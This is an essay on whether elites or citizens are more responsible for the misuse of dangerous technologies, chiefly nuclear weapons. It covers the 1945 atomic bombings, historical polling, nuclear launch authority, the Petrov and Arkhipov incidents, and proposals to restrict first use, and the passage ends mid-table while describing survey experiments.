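# Elites, citizens and the control of dangerous technologies, from nuclear weapons and nuclear power to advanced AI

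## What is being asked, and how evidence can answer it

A few technologies let a small number of people kill or endanger a very large number of others. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Nuclear power stations, chemical weapons and biological weapons raise related dangers, and governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies build. How a society should control these technologies, and who should do it, is as much a question of political theory as of engineering. One common view is that the people at the top are to blame, because presidents, generals and company heads put these inventions to terrible uses that ordinary people would have refused if asked. A rival view is that frightened or vengeful majorities would do worse, and that calmer leaders restrain them.

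Nobody can test either answer in that form. The slogan "elites misuse technology, the people do not" combines three questions that need separate evidence: who decided, who wanted it, and who could have stopped it.

The question "Who decided?" is the easiest to settle and the least informative. Officials have to sign the order, license the plant or release the money, so the answer is nearly always "an elite". The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in a 1953 essay on atomic energy, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) excerpts, that a relatively small number of people determine most policy in the systems that the West calls democratic. This applies to sewers and vaccination as well as bombs. If small groups take almost all decisions, good and bad, then finding a small group behind a bad one is no evidence that elites made it bad. The fact that a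 few officials ordered the atomic bombings of 1945 is therefore not enough to show that elite control was at fault.

"Who wanted it?" is a question about attitudes, which can differ from what people's formal roles would suggest. Citizens may support a decision they had no part in, and a leader may take a step against his own judgement because voters demand it. "Who could have stopped it?" is a question about vetoes. A legislature might have refused the money, an officer might have refused the order, and voters might have removed the government if they had known in time. Some people who hold a veto may not want to use it, while others may want a veto but have none.

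The question worth arguing about is whether the outcome would have been different if citizens had made the decision. This counterfactual test fits Dahl's 1957 definition of power, which the political scientist Baldwin recalls in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Under that definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. If a president orders what voters would have ordered anyway, he has made the decision, but the result is the same as if they had made it.

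Before anyone can apply the test, it needs to specify what it means to have "held the decision" and which citizens would have held it. Holding the decision could mean voting within the hour on what citizens then knew, or voting after months of argument with access to the officials' own files, and the results could well differ. As for which citizens, Sterre van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that because nuclear weapons can harm people far beyond the state that owns them, no national electorate includes everyone who ought to have a say. A majority in the attacking country might approve a strike that the people underneath it would presumably reject.

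### Elite, public and misuse

The elite is the small group with direct power over a technology: heads of government, senior officials and officers, regulators, leading experts and company leaders, such as the chief executive of a firm that runs reactors. The public is citizens without such power, such as a schoolteacher voting in a referendum on those reactors. They exert influence through votes, protest, polls, juries or refusal to cooperate. Misuse is deliberate use that does serious harm, or knowingly imposing serious risk on people who did not agree to it. A government that tests a bomb upwind of villages, knowing where the fallout will go, misuses it even if it wishes the villagers no harm. Pure accidents do not count as misuse, but the line is hard to draw when managers ignored warnings or a regulator had come to serve the industry it was meant to supervise.

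This idea of an elite is narrower than the one in the long American debate over who rules. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, the sociologist Domhoff defines a power elite as the people who fill the roles in a network of organisations that maintains the social order and shapes new policy. Researchers dispute whether such people form a single bloc. Floyd Hunter concluded in 1953 that a relatively small number of corporate leaders held power in Atlanta. A few years later, Dahl traced decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven and found that different people had the most influence in each area. Domhoff reports that later studies of Atlanta, some of them using a method like Dahl's, supported Hunter's conclusion. He also rejects Dahl's interpretation of New Haven.

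It is safer to examine each decision about a dangerous technology separately than to assume that elites act as a bloc. Generals, physicists and finance ministers have different budgets and fears, and in a given dispute one of these groups may side with most citizens against the others. When elites are split in this way, a decision attributed to "the elite" is the one that the winning faction wanted.

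"The public" does not have a single will either. The theorist Steven Lukes treated the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with badly polluted air, as a case of domination, in which people submit to what harms them. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed there was no trade-off between clean air and jobs, when he needed to examine whether there was one. People in a town beside a reactor may face a similar trade-off, between safety and jobs. People in a town downwind bear the risk without getting the wages, and a national majority may not share the interests of either town.

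### Democracy or guardianship

Dahl returned to nuclear weapons in a short book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), whose subtitle set democracy against guardianship, his name for rule by a qualified minority instead of by citizens as equals. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he adapted from the book and gave in Chile, Dahl traced the idea of guardianship from Plato and Confucius to Lenin's vanguard party. He judged that probably no other field of policy made a stronger case for it than nuclear arms, since few matters are as complex and none could affect more people.

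He presented the case for guardians fairly. Guardians need moral and technical knowledge, and they need virtue, which in the old sense means the ability and the will to pursue the public good. Their advocates claim only that the scientists and officers who manage the arsenal have enough of both qualities, or that a country could find and train others who do.

Van Buuren also examines speed as an argument for guardianship. Ballistic missiles may leave only minutes between detection and impact, so a state that means to retaliate before its weapons or government are destroyed needs one person to decide without debate. But the argument covers only that situation. A state considering a first strike has no missile coming at it. According to a 1985 American estimate, Washington would have had two or three days after a Soviet attack on Europe to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which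 is long enough to consult a group of discreet legislators. Submarines could also retaliate days or weeks after an attack, although someone with authority would have to survive to give the order, or have delegated that authority beforehand to unelected officers. The argument also doesn't apply to slower decisions, such as which weapons to build and where to aim them.

Dahl's main objection concerned moral questions, such as whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a state may threaten to do something it would be wrong to do, when it should fire and at which targets, and at what point surrender would be better than fighting on. Technical knowledge can inform the answers, but it does not supply them. He saw no reason to think that the small group making nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspected that specializing might even weaken the moral ability they had.

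One of his examples shows the limits of expertise by comparing two strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, virtually all Americans die. The second offers a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but war would kill about a quarter of them. On expected deaths alone, the first strategy is better whenever the second makes war more than four times as likely. But nobody knows those probabilities, and scientific or military expertise can't settle whether the end of a whole society is only four times as bad as the loss of a quarter of it.

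Dahl was also unimpressed by the experts' technical record. When the United States decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics gave the obvious warning that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by the time of the lecture the Pentagon was suggesting a return to single warheads. As late as 1982 the warning centre of the North American air-defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

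He also used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Most people chose the certain 200. When the experimenters described the same programmes by the number who would die, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones. The result weakens the guardians' claim to better judgement under risk, without showing that citizens judge any better. It also casts doubt on using a single poll question to find out what the public wants.

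On virtue, Dahl relied on Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and on John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they can protect themselves. Voters can take back authority they have delegated, but if they hand it to guardians they "alienate" it, in Dahl's term, and could recover it only by revolution. He conceded that peoples make mistakes, but held that undemocratic leaders had made the worst blunders of the century and that a people free to err can also learn. He offered the maxims as practical judgements, not as laws. His historical evidence comes from dictatorships, so it is weaker evidence against giving an elected government a free hand over one class of weapon.

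Dahl thought Americans already had that arrangement. A review of the book in Foreign Policy In Focus quotes him as saying that citizens had handed a small group "decisions of incalculable importance to ourselves and mankind", and that it was far from clear how they could recapture a control they had never possessed. On his account, this can happen without a coup if citizens know too little to set the terms on which they delegate. The 1953 essay had already blamed secrecy for putting such decisions in a few hands. Kennette Benedict, a former executive editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes much the same complaint about the whole period since 1945, and adds that even most elected representatives have had no accepted part in nuclear policy. Dahl proposed ways of bringing citizens into these decisions, but the reviewer found them too slight and preferred to abolish the weapons.

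Even if Dahl was right that guardians control the decision, it does not follow that they do more harm than citizens would in their place.

### What would count for and against

A theory of elite rule can easily become impossible to refute. Dahl's *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) describes how a believer who finds that the visible leaders do not rule can suppose that hidden leaders stand behind them, and others behind those. The thesis about technology can be protected from evidence in similar ways. If voters wanted the harm, someone can reply that leaders had manipulated them, and if leaders held back, someone can reply that they did so only because they feared the voters. Either reply may be true in a particular case, but each needs its own evidence. It therefore helps to decide in advance which observations would count for or against the thesis.

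| What happened | Bearing on the claim that elites drive misuse | What could undo the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Officials secretly did harm that most citizens opposed | For | Citizens opposed the wider policy but would have accepted this act |
| Public pressure forced officials to hold back | For | Officials had other reasons and used opinion as an excuse |
| Citizens demanded harm and officials delivered it | Against | Officials had stirred up the demand themselves |
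| Officials held back although most citizens wanted the harm | Against | Citizens would have changed their minds on learning the cost |

Van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives a possible example of harm done secretly and against the public's wishes. When most Americans had turned against the Vietnam War, their government reportedly made repeated threats to use an atomic bomb against Hanoi. But people who wanted the war to end could also have favoured a threat that might end it. Without polling on the threat itself, the case is rather weak evidence.

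Cases in which elites and citizens agree are even weaker evidence. The political scientists Gilens and Page compared the influence of average citizens, economic elites and interest groups on 1,779 policy issues in the United States. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Exploring Elitist Democracy*, they observe that average and affluent citizens tend to want the same things, so ordinary people may often appear to "win" while having no effect of their own. The elites in that study are the well-off rather than those who control a technology, but the difficulty is the same.

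Archives are the best source on who decided and why. Historians can learn from minutes and memoranda which options officials considered, who dissented, and whether anybody mentioned public opinion. The files do not show what citizens would have chosen, and they miss influence that nobody needed to write down. Walker's *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966) criticises a theory in which the average citizen initiates no policy but still has some power, because leaders must compete for votes. If a president drops an option for fear of losing the next election, the record may not mention voters. Restraint is also harder to document than harm, because a strike that nobody ordered leaves no damage to study.

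Public statements are a poor substitute for the files as evidence of whether leaders would use nuclear weapons. Van Buuren points out that leaders who want to deter an enemy must say they are willing to fire, whether or not they are, and so must candidates for office. A vote for a candidate who sounds resolute is therefore not consent to a nuclear strike.

Polls are the usual source for what citizens wanted. They record how people answered a particular question, worded a particular way, on a particular day. A poll taken after the event measures approval of something already done, and no respondent has to live with having given the order. Survey experiments are better at identifying what changes people's answers. Researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario, so apart from chance, any difference in the answers must come from the difference in the versions. They can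 test whether, say, a higher death toll lowers support for a strike. But the scenario is still imaginary, and people who have held real authority are hard to recruit.

Official inquiries can often compel testimony and open company files, so they are good at establishing who knew of a danger and who might have stopped it. They also reveal behavior by experts that an opinion poll would miss. The mathematician John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, later wrote, in remarks that Dahl quotes, of scientists whose beliefs bordered on the religious and who stated remote possibilities as certainties. But the government usually picks an inquiry's members, and because inquiries usually follow disasters, they seldom study plants where the same conduct did not lead to one.

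Referendums come closest to the counterfactual test, because citizens actually make the decision. Governments have held referendums on reactors but hardly ever on the use of weapons, and several of the reactor votes came soon after an accident, when people were still frightened by it. Someone also has to write the question. Baldwin recounts Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's 1962 objection to Dahl's New Haven study, which was that influence lies partly in keeping proposals from coming up at all. A government that lets citizens vote only on closing one plant still makes most of the decisions itself.

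## Who decides on nuclear use, from 1945 to today

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since, so the two bombings are the only case in which historians can compare leaders' decision to use them with what citizens thought of it.

### Who knew, and who gave advice

Few people could have objected to the bomb beforehand, because few knew of it. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom had no idea what they were making. In 1944 the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders, because it needed their help to get the funding approved without debate. Harry Truman heard only hints as vice-president. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him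 president.

Secretary of War Henry Stimson then set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators, to advise on the new weapon. None of them held elective office, though James Byrnes, a former senator, sat as Truman's representative. Ptak (2009), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, reprints the committee's advice that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a "dual target", meaning a base or war plant with houses around it. The committee's panel of physicists, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The committee members discussed how to use the bomb and more or less assumed that the country would use it.

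One of them, the navy under-secretary Ralph Bard, had second thoughts in late June and asked, without success, that Japan be given a few days' warning. Britain held an actual veto, since Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed at Quebec in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain consented in early July with little discussion.

Most of the organised dissent came from scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, who understood the weapon but had no authority over it. In June a group under the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if the United States used it in a surprise attack, the country would lose the world's trust and set off an arms race. They also doubted that Americans would want their country to be the first to use the bomb if they understood its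 effects. In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. The petition moved slowly through army channels, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The laboratory's managers also polled their own staff that July, and 150 of about 250 scientists answered. Ptak (2008) reports that only 15% chose to use the weapons in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, from five options reprinted by Foreign Policy In Focus. Nobody had defined a military demonstration, so some respondents may have pictured a bomb on a real target. Arthur Compton, who had asked for the poll, later counted that group as supporters of military use. The poll still shows that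 people with full technical knowledge disagreed, and that most of them wanted something milder than the Interim Committee recommended.

### What Truman decided

Truman presided over a decision about invading Japan, but nobody seems to have asked him to decide on using the bomb in the same way, although the traditional account says he weighed the two and chose the bomb. American Heritage describes a meeting at which he asked General George Marshall for his views and heard the military chiefs recommend landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, as the "least costly worthwhile operation" available.

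The historian Wellerstein builds on this absence in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*. He cites General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and did much of the planning. Groves described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". The army's written directive of 25 July fits that description. It ordered the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four cities after about 3 August, and to drop others as soon as they were ready. The attack on Nagasaki therefore needed no further order from Washington.

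Truman did intervene once, by backing Stimson's demand to take Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. Wellerstein believes that Truman misunderstood even this choice. Stimson had contrasted Kyoto with Hiroshima so strongly that Truman probably took Hiroshima for a military base, and he learned otherwise only on 8 August. He had no forewarning of Nagasaki. The evidence that he misunderstood is indirect but suggestive. In his diary for 25 July, Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". Drafts of his radio address of 9 August called Hiroshima "purely a military base", but the version he read out, after photographs of the ruined city had reached him, omitted "purely". The officers and scientists who picked the targets knew that the target was not purely military, because they had agreed in May that any strictly military target should lie inside a larger area open to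 blast damage.

The Truman Library Institute, which gave the book its 2026 award, called this a "bold and arresting interpretation". Truman may instead have known enough to guess the rest and preferred not to ask. On either reading, he contributed least to the decision, though he was the only elected member of the group. Stimson, Groves and the target planners made most of the choices.

### What Americans said afterwards

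Gallup found in August 1945 that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan and 10% disapproved. Gallup says it conducted the interviews shortly after the emperor announced that Japan would surrender, so people were judging an act that seemed to have just ended the war.

A *Fortune* survey published that November gave people more choices (Jackson, 1946, *The Quarter's Polls*). In it, 53.5% thought the United States should have bombed the two cities as it did, and 22.7% said it should quickly have used many more bombs "before Japan had a chance to surrender". Another 13.8% would have dropped the first bomb on an unpopulated area, and 4.5% would have used none. In Canada, 77% said the Allies should have used the bomb.

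The 22.7% who wanted Japan bombed before it could surrender matter to the argument about elites, because they wanted to punish Japan as well as end the war. In the same survey, 55.9% thought most Japanese people were naturally cruel and brutal, although the published tables don't show whether the same respondents gave both answers. More than half thought Japan would have fought on for six months or longer without the bomb, a view that historians dispute and that may overstate what the bomb achieved. Approval did not always mean enthusiasm for the weapon. In a December poll, 34% of Americans wished that nobody had ever discovered it.

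Support has fallen a long way since. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports later Gallup readings of 53% in 1990 and between 53% and 59% up to 2005. In Pew's own survey of June 2025, 35% called the bombings justified, 31% called them unjustified and a third were not sure. In 2015 the split had been 56% to 34%, but interviewers that year did not offer "not sure" as an answer. It is probably fairer to compare only people who took a side, among whom the share calling the bombings justified fell from about 62% to 53%. Wording also matters a good deal. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, gives 46% approval for 2015, ten points below Pew's figure for that year.

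Opinion also differs widely by sex and age. In 2025, 51% of men but 20% of women thought the bombings justified, and adults under 30 leaned against them by 44% to 27%. Gallup (2005) found a similar gap between the sexes, with 73% of men and 42% of women approving.

### Would citizens have chosen differently?

The counterfactual test concerns how Americans would have voted in July 1945, so later polls don't help with it. *Time* reported a wartime *Fortune* survey in which more than 80% rejected a deal that would have spared Japan's home islands from occupation if Japan withdrew from China, Malaya and other conquests. When American bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, killing perhaps 100,000 people, there was little protest in the United States. If voters had learned that a single bomb could do the same and might end the war, a large majority would very probably have approved its use.

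It is harder to predict how voters would have decided if they had seen the secret files. The Chicago poll, the closest thing to a test, suggests that knowledge made people more cautious. But the scientists were thinking hard about a future arms race, and they had not seen the forecasts of invasion casualties or the intercepted Japanese messages. Voters who knew all this, and knew that Japan might be allowed to keep its emperor, might have split. Ignorance of the death toll is a less convincing explanation for the approval in August, because although Truman had called Hiroshima a military base, newspapers were by then printing estimates of up to 200,000 dead, which was too high.

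The case that the public would have done the same is weaker for Nagasaki than for Hiroshima. The *Fortune* question covered both bombs together, and nobody asked whether the United States should have waited more than three days for Japan's answer. A public vote between the two attacks might have delayed the second, if only because votes take time.

The atomic bombings of Japan, the best-known harm done with nuclear weapons, therefore give little support to the claim about elites. A few officials decided in secret, but a national vote, which would also have excluded the people of Hiroshima, would probably have approved at least the first attack. A substantial minority of Americans wanted to go much further.

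### How authority came to rest with one person

On 10 August 1945, Truman ordered an end to atomic bombing unless he expressly approved it. He told his cabinet that he disliked killing "all those kids". *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* describes this as the moment when Truman stopped letting the military and his advisers run the operation. The rule that only the president may order nuclear use grew out of that decision and began as a restraint on the armed forces.

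Truman kept nuclear weapons in civilian custody until the Korean War. When commanders pressed for access to the bombs during the Berlin crisis of 1948, he told them that this "isn't a military weapon" and that its use was to "wipe out women and children". Ross reports that during the Korean War Truman handed a small number to the military as part of an unspoken bargain for its support while he dismissed the popular General Douglas MacArthur. *The Burden of the Bomb*, a review by the former CIA official Lauder, quotes Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman gathered power over nuclear weapons in his own office "to make sure they were not used again".

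An arrangement built around one president's reluctance does not guarantee that later presidents will share it. The president has not always held this authority alone, either. Dwight Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to launch if nobody could reach him, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*.

### A launch order today, step by step

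An American launch can begin with a warning of attack. Satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, ground radars confirm the tracks some minutes later, and duty officers judge whether the signals are real. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast may take much less. The president can also decide to strike first, without any warning of attack.

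Officers then connect the president with his advisers, normally including the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. The head of Strategic Command describes the available options. During an attack, that briefing might last only a few minutes. *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006), by a former Pentagon policy chief, traces the formal chain of command from the president through the secretary of defense to the operational commanders. The president may consult anyone but does not need anyone's consent, including the secretary's.

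To order a nuclear strike, the president chooses an option from the papers in a briefcase that a military aide carries, then identifies himself to a command centre with a code from a card. This confirms his identity, but not whether he is sober, well informed or acting lawfully. The command centre sends the crews a short coded message with the plan, the timing and the codes that unlock the weapons, and the crews compare it with sealed codes in their safes. Five two-person crews oversee each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and two crews can launch them by turning their keys. Land-based missiles can leave within about five minutes of the order and submarine missiles within about fifteen, and nobody can recall them after launch.

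| Step | Who could refuse or stall | What this would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officers judging the sensor data | Stops a false alarm early, but has no effect on a first strike that the president starts |
| Conference | Senior civilian and military advisers | May persuade or delay the president, who can still go to the command centre without them |
| Order | The president | Ends the matter |
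| Authentication | Officers at the command centre | Delays the order until a superior replaces them or another centre takes over |
| Launch | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | One missile crew changes nothing if two others comply. A submarine crew can hold back its own missiles, and bombers can still turn round |

Officers have a duty to disobey a plainly illegal order. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that if a president gave him an illegal order, he would tell the president it was illegal and offer lawful alternatives. But military lawyers review the standard attack plans in advance, so an officer ordered to carry one out would have little reason to think the order illegal. The armed services also don't encourage doubt among launch crews. When Major Harold Hering asked during missile training in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane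 president, the air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Slocombe explains that the system's designers must make sure both that nobody fires without authority and that everybody fires when a proper order comes. His list of things that could go wrong with a valid order includes "simple refusal to obey", alongside enemy action and failed communications. From the designers' point of view, a crew member who disobeys a valid order is a failure of the system, even if the refusal prevents a catastrophe.

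Advisers probably have more influence than the crews, because they can speak before the president gives an order. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out that a president with sole authority depends on the military for both information and options. An adviser may also try to intervene informally. In 1974, as he faced impeachment, Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up a telephone "and in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead". His defense secretary, James Schlesinger, later said that he had told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. No written record of this instruction has been found, and it would have had no legal basis.

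### Petrov and Arkhipov

People who argue that a subordinate can stop a nuclear war usually cite two Soviet officers. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the satellite warning system signalled one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he did not trust the new system and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He was right. The sensors had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

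Popular accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Historians are more cautious, because he did not control any missiles and had not been ordered to launch. If he had passed the alarm on as genuine, officers above him could still have waited for the ground radars, which showed nothing. But tensions were high that autumn, and it is hard to be sure how the ageing Soviet leadership would have responded in the few minutes it had.

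The case of Vasili Arkhipov is more dramatic and rests on weaker evidence. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, was aboard and helped calm him.

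Other veterans doubted that Savitsky ever gave such an order. In Arkhipov's own account, which became widely known only much later, the worst moment came while the submarine was on the surface. American aircraft were firing past the conning tower, and Savitsky took this for an attack and ordered a dive. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling. The familiar story that three officers had to agree and one voted no is also uncertain, because formal instructions reserved the decision for Moscow and the captains remembered their oral instructions differently.

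Despite these doubts, both episodes suggest that a person with some room for judgement can interrupt a mistake. AI in nuclear command could weaken that safeguard. The episodes are much weaker evidence that people would resist a deliberate order, because neither man defied his head of government. Both were also trained officers, so these are cases of one part of the elite correcting another. People remember the men who held back, but there is no record of those who would have gone ahead.

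### The rules in other nuclear states

No nuclear state is known to give its legislature a vote on whether to launch. Van Buuren cites a 2010 comparison that found that the executive made the decision in every country for which information was available. In Britain the prime minister decides, and submarines carry the prime minister's sealed instructions in case an attack destroys the government. In France the president decides and two military officials verify the order. In wartime the power may pass to a person outside Paris whose name is secret, so nobody could hold that person to account. Israel appears to require two people to authorise a launch.

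India gives the decision to a political council under the prime minister, and plans to retaliate after a delay instead of within minutes. In Pakistan, a joint civilian and military body has formal authority, though most observers think the army dominates it. Russia's president shares the command equipment with the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and outsiders disagree about whether he needs the agreement of one of them to order a strike. China's arrangements are largely secret, but the Communist Party's top military commission controls the weapons. A 2022 North Korean law gives the power to the country's leader alone and provides for automatic retaliation if an enemy attacks the command system.

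Small groups also made the earlier decision about whether to have nuclear weapons at all. According to Slocombe, no country, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, has acquired them after a meaningful public debate. He adds that most of the countries that decided against the bomb, such as Canada and Sweden, also did so in very small circles. Germany and Japan, where there was more open argument, are the exceptions.

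### Do the weapons require this?

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a country must choose between nuclear weapons and democracy. She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. On her reading, the American constitution deliberately placed two checks on war. Congress had to declare it, and then the population had to fight it. Soldiers could refuse. Harvard Magazine gives her example of the 250,000 men who deserted the Confederate army and helped cause its defeat in the Civil War. Launching a missile requires neither a declaration of war nor an army, so it bypasses both checks.

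Her second complaint is secrecy. By the magazine's count, presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered nuclear use or came close to it on nine occasions. Scarry says the public knew about only one at the time and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later. She wants presidents to report such episodes every year, Congress to impeach any president who fights without a declaration of war, and the military draft to return so that the whole population has a stake in the decision. She ultimately wants to abolish nuclear weapons.

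Scarry explains well how nuclear weapons remove the need for cooperation, but her prediction that cooperation would bring restraint is less convincing. Both of the checks she describes were in place when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Congress had declared war on Japan with a single dissenting vote, millions of drafted men were in uniform, and the public approved. Scarry also notes that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the bomb, but presidents fought in Korea and Vietnam with ordinary armies and no declaration, so the bomb cannot be the whole explanation.

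Van Buuren reaches a similar conclusion more carefully, by separating what the weapons make unavoidable from what governments have chosen. She counts the concentration of power in one person and most nuclear secrecy as choices. Both follow from a belief that deterrence works only if retaliation is certain and the enemy has no doubt about the leader's resolve. A government could decide instead that the existence of its arsenal is enough to deter an enemy. It could then retaliate late or not at all, and publish far more about costs, accidents and plans. American nuclear documents, she notes, take an average of 57 years to reach the public. Citizens would be in the strange position, though, of relying on a threat that they believed their government would never carry out.

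Other limits on democratic control would remain under any strategy. A nuclear war may destroy the courts, parliaments and voters that could have punished whoever started it. It also moves too fast for people to withdraw their support partway through, as they can in a long conventional war. Foreign victims have no vote in the country that fires. This includes citizens of allied states under an American nuclear guarantee, who may become targets because of weapons they do not control. Van Buuren concludes that control of nuclear weapons can never be fully democratic, but could be much more democratic than it is.

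The argument from speed covers only retaliation, and van Buuren shows that it has gaps even there. According to a 1954 estimate, ten large hydrogen bombs could effectively destroy Britain. After such an attack, a quick counterstrike would have little left to protect, so readiness to fire at once matters only for deterrence beforehand. The record gives the argument even less support in cases of first use. The planners of 1945 had months, and the crises in which Eisenhower, Johnson and Nixon reportedly considered using nuclear weapons did not begin with missiles in the air. Those crises included Taiwan, Berlin, China's bomb programme and North Korea's shooting down of a spy plane.

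Sharing the decision is hardest before a pre-emptive strike, when a president believes that an enemy is about to fire and may have only hours to act. A few legislators chosen in advance could be consulted by telephone in that time. The greater danger is that the enemy would learn of the discussion and attack at once. That is a reason to keep the group small and discreet, but hardly a reason to let the president decide alone.

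### An elected commander, or the consent of Congress

Defenders of presidential authority reply that it is already a form of democratic control, because voters choose the president, who is a civilian, and the rule keeps the bomb away from unelected generals. Slocombe argues that all democracies reserve some military powers for the executive, which remains ultimately answerable to parliament. He also doubts that more public involvement would always mean more caution. In the United States, political alarm over supposed "gaps" with the Soviet Union pushed governments to build more weapons than they might otherwise have thought necessary, and popular pressure very probably encouraged India and Pakistan to test theirs openly.

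Truman's history partly supports this reply, since he used his authority to hold the military back. But the reply is a case for the president over the generals, and critics are asking for a second elected body to share the decision with the president. Holding a leader accountable only afterwards is also a poor safeguard against nuclear use, because there may be nobody left to do it.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have tried for years to add that second body. Their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would forbid a president to launch a nuclear first strike without authorisation from Congress. *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023), from Senator Markey's office, describes the act as a way to reaffirm Congress's constitutional power to declare war. In a December 2024 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2024),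 they urged President Biden to change the policy himself before he left office, but he did not.

The bill would not restrict retaliation, so the need to respond quickly is not an argument against it. The more serious objection is that some allies rely on an American promise to use nuclear weapons first if they are losing a conventional war, and an enemy might doubt that Congress would ever agree. The bill's drafting also has a weakness, because the president would still judge whether an enemy had already launched. Requiring a vote would not guarantee restraint either, since the Congress of 1945 would almost certainly have authorised the attack on Hiroshima.

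The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group. A separate amendment from Senator Markey's office (2025) would have had Congress declare that a first strike without a declaration of war violates the Constitution. *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, lists referral to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as the latest action on the Senate version and shows no roll-call vote.

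## What citizens and officials say they would do

Giving Congress or the voters a say over nuclear first use would prevent a strike only if they were more reluctant than the president. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, so political scientists have described hypothetical wars to people and asked what they would do. Many of these studies test the idea of a "nuclear taboo", that since 1945 people have come to see the use of nuclear weapons as almost unthinkable. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about ninety academic articles on the subject in ten years, more than 40% of which relied mainly on surveys.

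### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story. Suppose 200 people read that a strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and another 200 read that it would kill two million. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured. If 50% of the first group and 40% of the second choose the strike, the ten-point difference is an estimate of how much the higher death toll reduced support. The estimate is rough, because with groups of this size, chance alone can shift the difference by about ten points in either direction.

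This kind of estimate is more reliable than the overall level of support for a strike, which also depends on everything the researchers held constant, such as who started the war and which options respondents had.

Press, Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Aversion* (2013) was the first widely copied study to apply the method to the nuclear taboo. It found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that their answers depended largely on the weapon's military usefulness. It also suggested that elites might not differ much from the public, which later studies have disputed.

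### The Iran scenario

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then created a modern version of the choice between bombing and invasion that Truman faced in the traditional account. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran responds to economic sanctions by attacking an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. By this point in the story, the war has killed more than 10,000 American service members (Preble 2017, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*). The president can send the army on to Tehran, which would probably kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to frighten the government into surrendering.

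Each respondent read one of three versions of the bombing. The researchers asked which option people preferred and whether they would approve if the president ordered the bombing.

| Air attack offered instead of a ground war costing 20,000 American lives | Preferred the air attack | Would approve of it |
|---|---|---|
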